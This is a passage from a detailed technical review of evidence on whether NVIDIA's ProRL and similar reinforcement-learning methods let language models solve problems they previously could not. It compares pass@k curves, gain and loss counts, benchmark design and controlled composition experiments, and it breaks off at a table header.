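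ProRL stays ahead on arc_1d and boxnet. In arc_1d, the model sees a few rows of digits before and after a change, and must work out the rule and apply it to a new row. In boxnet, it plans how several robot arms should move coloured boxes to matching targets. The boxnet curves cover the most attempts, and ProRL was still almost 15 points ahead after 16,384. This is the best evidence in the study for NVIDIA's claim that the training made some previously unsolved problems solvable.

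On boxnet, however, ProRL scores about the same with 8 attempts as the starting model does with 256 (21.0% and 20.9%), and about the same with 512 attempts as the starting model does with 16,384 (34.3% and 34.5%). Over most of the range, training raised the score about as much as making 32 times as many attempts. If that ratio held at higher numbers of attempts, the starting model would need about half a million to match ProRL's final score. The improvement therefore looks more like rare successes becoming much more frequent than like the model gaining a separate skill, although nobody has run the half-million attempts that would confirm this.

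Some scores also jump oddly at the largest budgets. On average, each extra attempt should add less to pass@k than the one before, because the problems easiest for the model tend to be solved first. On the 20-vertex graphs, the starting model improved by 4 points between 512 and 1,024 attempts, so the next 1,024 attempts should have added at most about 8 points, but they added 36. On arc_1d, both models' scores were nearly flat between 512 and 1,024 attempts and then rose by 10 or 11 points at 2,048. Sampling noise is unlikely to produce such large jumps on several tasks. The figures beyond 1,024 attempts may come from separate runs with different puzzles or settings, which would make the starting model's late recovery on the dice and 20-vertex tasks less certain.

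These tasks are also only examples, so they do not show how common each pattern is across the library. Out of about 100 tasks, the published curves cover nine of the first kind and three of each of the others.

### More varied wording, less varied answers

NVIDIA had used entropy to judge whether its method kept the model exploring. But a model can be uncertain about each next token even if nearly every response ends with the same answer. Wu and colleagues therefore measured both kinds of variety, using 32 responses to each question on five mathematics benchmarks:

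| Average over five benchmarks | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt accuracy | 54.5% | 65.4% |
| Entropy per token | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Entropy of final answers | 1.30 | 0.66 |
| Response length in tokens | 10,422 | 6,479 |

An answer entropy of 1.30 corresponds to about 3.7 equally common answers per question, and 0.66 to about 1.9. ProRL's wording became less predictable while its answers became more alike. NVIDIA's measures against entropy collapse may therefore have worked as intended at the token level but still left the model with fewer answers to try.

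Part of this fall comes from higher accuracy, because a model that finds the right answer more often will also repeat it more often. The measure also doesn't count different routes to the same answer. The fall still helps explain why extra attempts helped ProRL less. If a model has given the same wrong answer in nearly all of its first hundred attempts, its thousandth is unlikely to be right.

With equal numbers of attempts, the starting model wrote about 1.6 times as much text as ProRL, and about 2.1 times as much on AIME 2024. If both models had been limited to the same amount of text on AIME 2024, the starting model would have had about 3,900 attempts to ProRL's 8,192. This adjustment would favour ProRL, but halving the starting model's attempts would probably lower its coverage only slightly at such large budgets.

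### Problems chosen because models fail them

On many popular benchmarks, the starting model already solves nearly every question when given thousands of attempts, so few problems remain that reinforcement learning could newly solve. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a harder test and ran both ProRL models on it. The researchers, from the University of Tübingen and neighbouring institutes, had no part in developing ProRL.

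The team started from 53,682 problems in two public collections, DAPO-Math-17K and DeepScaleR. It kept only problems with whole-number answers, and removed multiple-choice questions and any problem that a 7-billion-parameter model solved within 16 attempts. It then took a random sample and, to check the reference answers, kept only problems for which at least one of two much stronger models, o4-mini-high and GPT-5-Mini, reached the same answer. The final benchmark has 181 problems, each of which at least one of the tested models failed to solve in 1,024 attempts.

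The researchers also found seven common faults in automatic checkers. For example, a checker that reads only the first boxed answer will reject a response that gives 20 and then corrects it to 25. Others rejected a correct set of numbers because the model listed them in a different order. The team designed its own checker to avoid such errors, so a failure on this benchmark is more likely to be a failure of reasoning.

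ProRL's starting model failed on 115 of the 181 problems. ProRL v1 solved 9 of these (7.8%) and v2 solved 11 (9.6%). Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that such training did not substantially expand what the model could solve.

Their main measure counts only gains, because it covers only problems that the starting model failed. The losses follow from the total number of problems that each model left unsolved:

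| Out of 181 problems | Starting model | ProRL v1 | ProRL v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved in 1,024 attempts | 115 | 137 | 142 |
| Solved | 66 | 44 | 39 |
| Gained | – | 9 | 11 |
| Lost | – | 31 | 38 |

ProRL v1 failed to solve nearly half of the problems that the starting model had solved, and v2 failed on more than half. On the larger set of benchmarks, they had failed on only 6% or 7% of such problems. The difference is unsurprising because the team chose problems that were hard for models of this size, and the starting model probably solved many of them only rarely. Since the answers are whole numbers, the starting model may also have got some right by luck.

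The small number of gains is more striking because NVIDIA took its mathematics training problems from DeepScaleR, one of the two collections behind this benchmark. ProRL's training therefore probably included some of the same problems. If so, thousands of training steps still left most of them unsolved after 1,024 attempts, as one would expect if the model never produced a correct answer to learn from.

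### How much could be chance

The same model gets different results from run to run. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) measured ProRL's starting model on AIME 2024 and found an average accuracy of 28.7%, with a spread of 4.8 points between runs. The lists of gained and lost problems also vary between sets of samples, so some of ProRL's gains and losses are probably due to chance.

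A simple control would show how many. Researchers would sample the starting model a second time, with the same budget and settings, and count the apparent gains and losses between the two draws. If a model solves a problem with probability $s$ on each attempt, the chance that it fails throughout the first draw of $k$ attempts and succeeds in the second is

$$(1-s)^k\left[1-(1-s)^k\right]=(1-s)^k-(1-s)^{2k}$$

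Averaged over all the problems, this is the difference between pass@2k and pass@k. The expected number of false gains is therefore the number of extra problems the model would solve with twice as many attempts, and the expected number of false losses is the same.

By this formula, chance could easily account for the gains. ProRL v1 gained five of the 1,547 mathematics questions. The control would produce as many if doubling the attempts per problem from 8,192 to 16,384 raised the starting model's coverage by only 0.3 points. For the 31 gains in other subjects, a rise of 1.7 points would be enough. Both rises are plausible, since the starting model's score on boxnet rose by 1.3 points over the same doubling. On the *MATH-Beyond* problems, a rise of five points between 1,024 and 2,048 attempts would produce nine gains, as many as v1 achieved.

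Chance is a much poorer explanation for the overall decline. It should produce about as many gains as losses, but v1 had 36 gains and 163 losses. If each of those 199 questions were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, this result would be about nine standard deviations from an even split. The models did become less likely to pass the checker on some questions within the stated budgets.

The control would help estimate how many of the gains and losses were real. If it produced 30 of each, subtracting them from the results for v1 would leave about six gains and 133 losses. This correction is rough because training also changes how many questions have very low success rates. A second draw from ProRL would be useful for the same reason. The control would not remove checker errors or correct answers reached by bad reasoning, so someone would still have to read the successful responses to the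 gained and lost questions.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues examined sampling noise in their own experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Gains that rested on one success were weak evidence, but many of the lost problems had been solved several times before training. The ProRL totals do not separate questions solved once from those solved several times.

### What later work disputes

Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that a model can learn to solve new problems even when its average pass@k falls. They followed problems that their starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, and found that some became solvable early in training. More problems stopped being solvable, however, so the average fell despite these gains.

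They attribute the losses to which problems the model trains on. If a model solves a problem once in a group of eight rollouts, its success rate is probably near one in eight, so it is almost certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's outputs on the responses it already produces most often. Only problems with no successes in the group leave much room for improvement. When the team restricted updates to those problems, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks, which suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't have to cause the losses.

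This is a good argument against relying on averages, but it is a weaker defense of ProRL's result. Wu and colleagues counted gains and losses separately, so the losses could not have hidden the gains. They still found only 36 gains for v1 and 48 for v2 among 3,404 questions. Failure in 256 attempts is also a fairly weak definition of "unsolvable". With a few thousand attempts, the starting model might have solved some of the problems that became solvable in the later experiments.

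Other work has repeated the crossing pattern without settling its cause. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The paper concludes that such training teaches the model to solve "essentially no problems" that it could not already solve. The results are too small to support so general a claim. The pass@64 figures match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the whole decline may be one problem.

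These tests don't show which part of NVIDIA's recipe caused the losses. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they compared complete recipes, and that separating the causes would require runs that differ in only one respect. Some losses may have little to do with reinforcement learning itself. On SimpleQA, for example, ProRL v1 failed 26 of the 101 factual questions that its starting model had answered. None of its five training domains gave it practice in recalling isolated facts, so long training of any kind on other material might have made it forget some of them.

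## Whether the gains depend on unfamiliar tasks

ProRL's most lasting gains came on generated puzzles, and it led to very few newly solved problems in mathematics. One explanation is that reinforcement learning extends what a model can do only in areas the model knew little about before that training. According to Wu and colleagues, the paper that introduced ProRL argues similarly that narrowing appears in specialised domains where the starting model was already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can expand reasoning substantially elsewhere. If this is right, Yue and colleagues may have found no expansion because they tested mainly mathematics and programming.

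### What "unfamiliar" can mean

A task may be unfamiliar because pretraining included little text like it, or because the reinforcement learning run left out that type of task, even if examples are common on the internet. Or only the details may be new, as when a model that has practised on hundreds of graph-colouring puzzles gets a graph it has not seen. Success on a new graph shows that the model did not just memorise answers, and success on a type of puzzle missing from the run shows that a skill carried over from other tasks. The argument about unfamiliar tasks concerns those that are rare in pretraining.

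NVIDIA's puzzle scores mostly measure success on new puzzles of familiar types, because the held-out puzzles in *Scaling Up RL* came from the same 96 Reasoning Gym tasks as the 37,000 training puzzles. If NVIDIA divided the training puzzles evenly, the model had about 385 of each type. In its August post, NVIDIA also claims "robust out-of-distribution generalization", meaning success on material unlike the training data, but does not name the tasks this claim is based on.

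Open documents only partly settle how to classify the three puzzles on which ProRL v1 kept its lead at the largest budgets:

| Puzzle | Did ProRL train on this type? | Was it rare in pretraining? |
|---|---|---|
| graph_color_vertex20 | Almost certainly, but perhaps not with 20 points | Probably not, since graph colouring is a textbook problem |
| arc_1d | Probably | Unknown |
| boxnet | Unknown | Unknown |

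NVIDIA monitored graph_color during training, so graph colouring was among the 96 tasks. NVIDIA does not give the size of the training graphs. If they had fewer than 20 points, the model extended a practised skill to larger cases. The evidence that arc_1d was included is NVIDIA's remark that the model often failed to improve on tasks from the "arc" category, so at least some tasks in that category were among the 96. NVIDIA does not mention boxnet. It was probably included, because NVIDIA used nearly the whole library, but the team may have had reasons for leaving out particular tasks.

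The uncertainty matters most for boxnet, which provided the best evidence of expansion. If the model had already practised the task, ProRL's 15-point lead would be an ordinary result of that practice rather than an impressive case of transfer.

Low scores do not show that a puzzle was rare in pretraining. The starting model solved none of the 20-point graphs with one attempt, although graph colouring is a standard topic in computer science. Unfamiliarity also cannot be the only cause of lasting gains. All 15 tasks for which Wu and colleagues published curves are generated puzzles from the same library, yet the starting model caught up with ProRL on nine of them and overtook it on three.

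### What text overlap can show

NVIDIA's only direct comparison with pretraining data concerns wording. NVIDIA's August post reports that ProRL's outputs had less n-gram overlap with that data, "indicating true innovation rather than rote memorization". An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. A common way to define the overlap between a response $Y$ and a body of text $C$ is

$$\text{overlap}_n(Y,C)=\frac{|G_n(Y)\cap G_n(C)|}{|G_n(Y)|}$$

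where $G_n$ is the set of n-grams in each. The post does not give the value of $n$, the body of text or any figures. Alibaba has not released the pretraining data for the Qwen model underlying ProRL, so an outside check would have to use a substitute.

Low overlap at a large $n$ is good evidence that a model is not copying passages, but weak evidence of new reasoning, because the wording can change while the method stays the same. For example, a sentence of 12 words contains eight runs of five words. Replacing the sixth word changes five of those runs, so the overlap can fall from 100% to 37.5% even if the new word is a synonym. A puzzle with random letters or numbers also leads to new text, even when the method is routine. ProRL's choice of tokens became less predictable during training, which could lower the overlap by itself. High overlap doesn't rule out new reasoning either, since a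 new proof can consist almost entirely of standard phrases.

A better test would compare the methods used in correct solutions from before and after training. Wu and colleagues did something related by measuring the probability each model assigned to reasoning written by other models. On the three OlympiadBench problems that only ProRL v1 solved, perplexity, which falls as that probability rises, was lower for ProRL than for the starting model. It fell from 1.41 to 1.28 on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and from 1.65 to 1.38 on Claude Sonnet 4's. But a perplexity of 1.41 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 71%, so the starting model, which had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, already assigned a high probability to most of DeepSeek-R1's text.

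On problems that neither model solved, training lowered the probability that the model assigned to the other models' reasoning. The perplexity of Sonnet 4's reasoning on AIME 2024, for example, rose from 8.76 to 14.91.

### Mathematics compared with other subjects

ProRL v2's discovery rate, the share of its solved questions that the starting model missed, was 0.7% in mathematics and 3.6% in other subjects, which seems to support the argument about unfamiliar areas. The full counts from Wu and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation:

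| ProRL v2 | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,547 | 1,857 |
| Solved by the starting model | 1,411 (91.2%) | 1,152 (62.0%) |
| Missed by the starting model | 136 | 705 |
| Gained by v2 | 9 | 39 |
| Gains as a share of missed questions | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Lost by v2 | 62 | 113 |
| Losses as a share of the starting model's solved questions | 4.4% | 9.8% |

The starting model had already solved most of the mathematics questions, which left v2 few to gain. Of the questions the starting model had not solved, v2 solved a slightly larger share in mathematics than elsewhere. The starting model's high coverage of mathematics can therefore account for the whole difference in discovery rates. Losses were also proportionally larger outside mathematics, so v2 had no net expansion there despite having more room for gains.

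This comparison is rough. The models had four times as many attempts at each mathematics question as at each of the others, so the mathematics questions that the starting model missed were probably harder. Nearly half of the missed questions in other subjects were factual questions from SimpleQA. Without them, the share that v1 gained outside mathematics rises from 4.4% to 7.5% (28 of 373), compared with 3.7% (5 of 136) in mathematics. That is twice the mathematics rate, but with only five gains in mathematics, chance could easily explain the difference. The largest share was on SciBench, where v1 gained 10 of 41 missed questions, but university science problems are hardly unfamiliar.

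High coverage could also hold back expansion during training. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that training gives a model little incentive to learn a new skill if the model can already solve its training problems within a reasonable number of attempts. If so, a harder test alone would not reveal expansion, because the model would probably not have learned the skill. This fits the result on the benchmark by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, where v2 gained only 11 of the 115 problems that its starting model had missed. But the result would also fit if reinforcement learning were generally unable to teach new skills. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need tasks where they control what the model knows at the start.

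### Learning an invented programming language

Sun and colleagues built their Manufactoria task to be unlike anything in pretraining. Its programs sort robots that carry coloured tape, using only two kinds of instruction. One removes a colour from the front of the tape and chooses the next step based on that colour, and the other adds a colour to the end. Solutions to the original game survived only as images on old websites, and the puzzles were new. In the family of puzzles that the model eventually mastered, a program must accept only tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. There were 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing.

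The starting model failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle. Because the puzzles are so similar, together these failures are stronger evidence than the failures on any one puzzle. If the test covered all 100 puzzles, the model failed 12,800 times, which puts the 95% upper bound on its average success rate at about 0.023%, or one in 4,300. After training, the model solved nearly every puzzle, so its success rate had risen at least 4,000-fold.

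The rewards explain how training got started. During the initial phase of partial credit, fewer than one program in 10,000 was fully correct. Each step used 768 rollouts, so a rate of one in 10,000 would produce a complete solution about once every 13 steps. These rare solutions give GRPO something to learn from once only complete solutions earn a reward. The sudden improvement came after roughly 450 further steps, or about 29 passes through the training puzzles.

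The team also tried replacing partial credit with practice on easier puzzles. This worked when the last practice set involved recognising repeated patterns, but failed when it involved reading the colours as binary numbers, although the two sets were about equally difficult. On a harder family of puzzles called PREPEND, the model never produced a complete solution, even with partial credit.

Although the programming language was new, the ideas behind it may have been familiar to the model. Sun and colleagues compare the game to building finite-state automata, simple machines that appear in computer science textbooks, but they argue that having so few instructions forces a different style of solution. The experiment is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve a family of problems it almost never solved before, but weaker evidence that the method was new to the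 model.

The team tested transfer by training the same starting model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. The task is not unfamiliar, because it is a popular informal test of language models. After 300 steps on 6,000 basic problems, the model solved 70–85% of new basic problems, 50–75% of easy ones, 15–50% of medium ones and less than 10% of hard ones. It also solved 60–70% of problems that combined features it had practised only separately, such as gravity and a moving container, up from almost none before training. The scores are averages over four runs, so they do not show how many problems the starting model could have solved with thousands of attempts.

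### New shortcuts from known steps

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* also controls the pretraining. The researchers trained a model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols, applying one rule at a time. They then used GRPO to teach it to reduce a long string to a single symbol, rewarding it only when it reached the correct symbol in the required format. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, which was too short for the rule-by-rule solutions to the harder problems.

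With 1,024 attempts, the starting model solved 62.5% of the problems at the easiest level and none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved problems at those two levels within 16 attempts by merging steps. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so the model learned to turn "bae" directly into "a". These merged steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule reductions by about iteration 12,500.

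Fine-tuning the model on its own successful responses improved it faster at first but then levelled off. That method copies everything in a successful response, including invalid steps that happened not to spoil the answer. GRPO also learns from failures. For a group of $G$ rollouts with $n$ successes, its push towards a particular kind of step is proportional to

$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

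where $k^+$ and $k^-$ are the numbers of successful and failed rollouts that contain the step. Suppose an invalid shortcut appears in one of four successes and six of twelve failures. The result is $0.25-0.5=-0.25$, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely, while fine-tuning on the successes would reinforce it.

The starting model in this experiment knew every rule, but the length limit left it no room to apply them one by one. Training gave it a shorter procedure for something it might have done with more space. The researchers found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, to simplify logical circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found valid shortcuts that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024 attempts. It also used them with new variable names and on one type of simplification that training had never required.

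### Combining functions the model already knows

Yuan and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. They wrote 25 Python functions that change a string, for example by removing its vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 116,000 correct answers to problems that used one function each. The prompts did not include the function definitions, so the model had to memorise what each function did.

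In the second stage, the model saw nested functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and had to predict the final string. Reinforcement learning gave a reward of 1 or 0 for the answer and used no KL penalty. There were 50,000 training problems and 16 per step, so one pass through them would take up to 3,125 steps. The test problems used functions that the team had held out of this second stage:

| Second stage of training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
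|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |

Practice on single functions raised the model's accuracy on them to about 90%. If combining functions required no further skill, the model should have solved about 81% of problems with two functions. It solved fewer, so it had to learn composition separately. After practising on pairs, it also solved about 15% of problems with four functions.

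Yuan and colleagues describe the starting model's pass@k on the hard problems as near zero. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from about 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. They see this widening lead as clear evidence of a new skill, but it could also appear if training only made rare successes more common. For example, if training raises a success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the lead grows from 0.09 points with one attempt to about 54 with 1,024, then shrinks to about 19 with 16,384.

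The held-out functions may also have been less new than they seem. The 25 functions include three pairs of duplicates. One pair repeats a string, one rotates it, and one interleaves strings. If the split separated a pair, the model would have practised combining a function identical to a held-out one. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reuses the task but keeps only 21 functions, removing those that duplicate others or leave most inputs unchanged. The duplicates do not explain how the model managed deeper nesting than it had practised.

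The best evidence of transfer comes from Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Yuan and colleagues taught the model the basic skills of the game by fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning only on the string functions. On Countdown problems with three numbers, accuracy was about 17% without the reinforcement learning, 20% after practice on single string functions, and 35% after practice that included pairs. A model that had practised the pairs but never learned the basic Countdown skills failed completely. These scores are averages over 32 responses, so they show that the model got better at a type of task missing from its reinforcement learning, but not that it could solve a wider range of problems.

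### When composition fails

Other experiments suggest that knowing separate skills is often not enough to solve problems that combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills produced good results on each, but the gains rarely carried over to problems that needed two skills together. Yuan and colleagues point out that this training never rewarded the model for combining skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that practice on separate skills might not be enough for combined tasks, although practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills.

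*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the string experiment. It chained algebra problems so that each answer fed into the next, and trained models on chains of three to five parts. Reinforcement learning helped considerably if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains, but produced no improvement otherwise, even though the model could solve each part. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues started with pairs, which their model sometimes solved, while a model that starts with chains of three to five parts may never succeed and so have nothing to learn from. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which used the string functions again, also found that reinforcement learning improved performance on unseen combinations after fine-tuning had supplied examples of composition.

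A model could also appear to combine skills when it has only learned to write longer answers. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) examined this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* by drawing Countdown solutions as trees that show the order of the calculations. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers and used tree shapes they had not practised. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and still struggled with some lopsided ones of the same depth, so difficulty depended on a solution's structure as well as its length.

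*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary problems by using the answer to one as an input to the next. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on chains of two problems reached 69% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 78%, compared with 58%. The models trained without chains already solved many of these chains, so the results show better reliability rather than an ability to solve new problems.

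### Whether a new combination is a new skill

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a reasoning strategy that combines existing abilities to solve problems the model could not solve before, so successful composition counts as a new skill by definition. A sceptic could reply that Llama had already seen many nested functions in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning only taught it to apply a familiar procedure to functions it had recently memorised. The fine-tuning on single functions may also have caused some of the difficulty. On problems with three functions, more than half of the fine-tuned model's responses ignored the nesting, and reinforcement learning on problems with two functions eliminated this error. Testing the original Llama model on nested functions with their definitions supplied would show how much of the skill it already had.

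Still, refusing to count new combinations would be unreasonable. A mathematician who proves a new theorem also combines known rules of inference, and someone can know those rules without being able to find the proof.

NVIDIA's broader claim of discovery also covers problems that require a different approach rather than a new combination of known skills. Controlled experiments give little support for the claim on such problems. *OMEGA* found that accuracy remained near zero in most tests of this kind. Sun and colleagues tested a model trained on bouncing-ball problems, and it also scored near zero when special starting conditions made the motion repeat perfectly. However, that training run lasted only 300 steps, so it does not show what several thousand would achieve.

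## Whether the gains depend on a weak starting model

ProRL's uneven results could also come from its starting model. If that model was unusually weak, or if its failures on puzzles had little to do with reasoning, it would have been easy to improve with reinforcement learning. The same training might then add much less to a better model.

### A small model with a large teacher

ProRL's starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was made by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate text written by a larger one. Its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, has 671 billion parameters, about 450 times as many. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *AceReason-Nemotron*, an NVIDIA paper on larger distilled models, that two earlier projects had found distillation more effective than reinforcement learning for small and medium-sized models, which made a distilled model a natural starting point.

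This history complicates any comparison of the model before and after ProRL training. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training the teacher with large-scale reinforcement learning, including a KL penalty and a reference policy replaced every 400 steps. ProRL's starting model did not go through that training, but it learned from text the teacher produced. If the teacher discovered a method through reinforcement learning and the small model copied it, the method would count in a test of ProRL as something the starting model already knew.

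The starting model is also weak in only one sense, at least in mathematics. Wu and colleagues tested three distilled models from the same family, using 32 responses per problem for accuracy and thousands for coverage:

| | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, average accuracy | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| AIME 2024, coverage | 93.3% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| OlympiadBench, average accuracy | 52% | 67% | 72% |
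| OlympiadBench, coverage | 92.7% | 96.0% | 95.9% |
| Minerva, average accuracy | 32% | 43% | 46% |
| Minerva, coverage | 71.7% | 71.7% | 71.7% |

The 1.5B model mainly lacked reliability. On AIME 2024, the smallest model is right less than half as often as the largest, but across all its attempts it solves only one problem fewer. The 14B model had 4,096 attempts per problem and the others had 8,192. Lucky answers probably inflate the coverage figures on AIME, but the pattern is similar on the other two benchmarks.

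### Right answers in the wrong place

The starting model looked much weaker on puzzles. *Scaling Up RL* reports that it did badly even on easy algebra and arithmetic. The prompts told it to write its answer between answer tags, but it consistently put it in a box, the format that NVIDIA's own mathematics prompts required. Reasoning Gym's standard extraction function reads only the text between the tags, so a boxed answer gets no credit even if it is correct.

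If a model reasons correctly with probability $s$ and uses the required format with probability $f$, and the two are independent, its measured success rate is $s\times f$. If it finds the right answer in 90% of attempts but uses the tags in only one attempt in a thousand, its measured rate is 0.09%. It then has a 1.4% chance of getting any credit in 16 attempts, the number NVIDIA used, and a 60% chance in 1,024 attempts. Training that only taught the model to use the tags would raise its measured rate a thousandfold, to 90%, without changing its reasoning.

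NVIDIA's researchers found that the model became highly accurate on the easy puzzles after training, and concluded that formatting is relatively easy to learn. That conclusion is sensible, but it means some of the 54.8-point gain on puzzles came from learning where to put the answer.

Wu and colleagues partly separated the two effects. They clarified the instructions and looked for an answer first between the tags, then in the last box, and finally in any text after the model's reasoning. They also wrote rules for individual puzzles, such as expanding powers into repeated multiplication for prime factorisation and removing extra spaces for palindromes. These changes left very little room for ProRL to improve reasoning on prime factorisation. The starting model now solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles in one attempt and 83% of the hard ones, while ProRL solved all of both.

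Formatting does not explain every low score. The starting model coloured 10% of graphs with 15 points correctly in one attempt, and all of them within 512 attempts. With 20 points, it solved none in one attempt and 37% within 512. Both tasks presumably require the same answer format, so the larger graphs must have been harder for another reason.

A fair retest would give both models the same clear instructions, accept any unambiguous answer and apply the same rules to both. Wu and colleagues came close to this, but they designed several of their rules for the starting model. On the dice puzzle, for example, they rewrote the reference answers in a different notation for that model only. Their rules for boxnet, the robot-arm puzzle, may also have been too lenient. The team discarded invalid parts of a plan and usually kept the first value when the model listed several where one belonged, which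 could turn a faulty plan into an acceptable one.

Another option is to put a worked example in the prompt so that the model can copy its format. But Guo and colleagues warn that examples in the prompt consistently made DeepSeek-R1 perform worse, and they recommend describing the problem and the output format directly. A model that learned from DeepSeek-R1 may react the same way, so researchers should test it with and without the example. A cleaner control would be to compare ProRL with a copy of the starting model trained briefly on format alone, with a reward for any answer between the tags, correct or not.

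Such a control would be most useful for boxnet, where ProRL kept its lead through 16,384 attempts. The puzzle requires a list of instructions in JSON, a strict data format. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1 was worse than existing models at structured output. Wu and colleagues suggest that better formatting may explain some of the expansion they observed, even though they measured it after cleaning up the answers. If many of the starting model's failures on boxnet came from plans the checker could not parse, ProRL's 15-point lead would be weaker evidence of better planning.

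Weakness alone did not guarantee improvement. The starting model had plenty of room to improve on the harder categories (abstract grids, code, cognition and games), but NVIDIA often saw little progress there. The model improved on the easy puzzles because it could already do most of what they required.

### What happened with larger models

If reinforcement learning finds new solutions mainly when the starting model is weak, larger models should show less expansion. Wu and colleagues applied their test to several other pairs of models. Skywork-OR1-7B and AceReason-Nemotron-7B share a starting model, the 7B member of the DeepSeek family. AceReason-Nemotron-14B began from the 14B member, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus from another 14B reasoning model. "Missed" questions in this table are those that the starting model never solved:

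| Trained model | Solved by starting model | Gained | Lost | Gains as a share of missed questions | Losses as a share of solved questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1 (1.5B) | 2,563 | 36 | 163 | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,771 | 28 | 56 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,771 | 26 | 86 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,441 | 8 | 23 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,497 | 16 | 23 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
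| OLMo-2-1B | 865 | 83 | 104 | 12.2% | 12.0% |

The 14B models had half as many attempts per question as the 7B models, and the team did not run LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, on them.

The 1.5B and 7B models gained almost the same share of the questions that their starting models had missed. The questions that a 7B model misses are probably harder, so ProRL's weaker starting point is even less likely to have given it an advantage. As model size increased, the share of questions that the starting models had solved but the trained models lost fell from 6.4% to about 1%. But the training recipes also differed, and they can have a large effect. The two 7B models, Skywork and AceReason, began from the same model, but Skywork lost 31 OlympiadBench problems and AceReason lost 6.

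Single-attempt accuracy improved at every model size. On five mathematics benchmarks, the average rose by 10.9 points for ProRL, 6.0 for AceReason-7B and 4.2 for AceReason-14B. Much of the difference arises because the larger models had fewer errors to correct. Training removed 24%, 19% and 17% of the models' errors, respectively. On AIME 2025, Chen, Yang and colleagues report a bigger gain from mathematics training alone for their 14B model (17.2 points) than for their 7B model (14.6 points).

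They also claim that reinforcement learning enabled their models to solve "previously unsolvable problems", citing gains in pass@k from 64 to 1,024 attempts. But in the counts from Wu and colleagues, both AceReason models lost more questions than they gained, and splits that uneven would arise by chance only about 1% of the time or less. The disagreement is partly about the number of attempts, since Wu and colleagues gave the 7B models 2,048 or 8,192. They did not test the 14B model on LiveCodeBench, so its claimed gains in programming have not been checked this way.

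OLMo-2-1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, appears to support the idea that weak models have more to discover. It gained 83 questions and lost 104. Its starting model had already undergone direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reinforcement learning that followed. But Wu and colleagues gave OLMo only 256 attempts per question and tested it only on mathematics.

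With so few attempts, chance could account for most of these changes. If doubling the attempts to 512 would have raised the starting model's coverage by 5.4 points, testing the same model a second time would produce about 83 gains and 83 losses. A rise of that size is plausible for a model that solved only 56% of the questions. The net loss of 21 questions is also small enough to be due to chance.

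Wu and colleagues ran a second experiment with the same budget but a stronger starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they trained with the DAPO method. Before training, Qwen solved 82% of the questions in AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, while OLMo solved 57%. After training, Qwen solved 45 of the 280 questions it had missed (16%), and OLMo solved 83 of the 658 it had missed (13%). OLMo's high discovery rate is therefore probably due more to the small budget than to a weak starting model.

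### How much room was left to improve

A stronger model could also show little expansion because it already solves nearly every test question, a limit Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Of the 600 questions in AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH500, the 7B starting model missed three and the DeepSeek 14B model missed two, so no training method could have shown much expansion on these tests.

The full set of benchmarks seems to offer more room, since each 7B or 14B pair left between 437 and 607 questions unsolved by both models. The detailed counts show what those questions were:

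| Unsolved by both models | AceReason-7B | Skywork-7B | AceReason-14B | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
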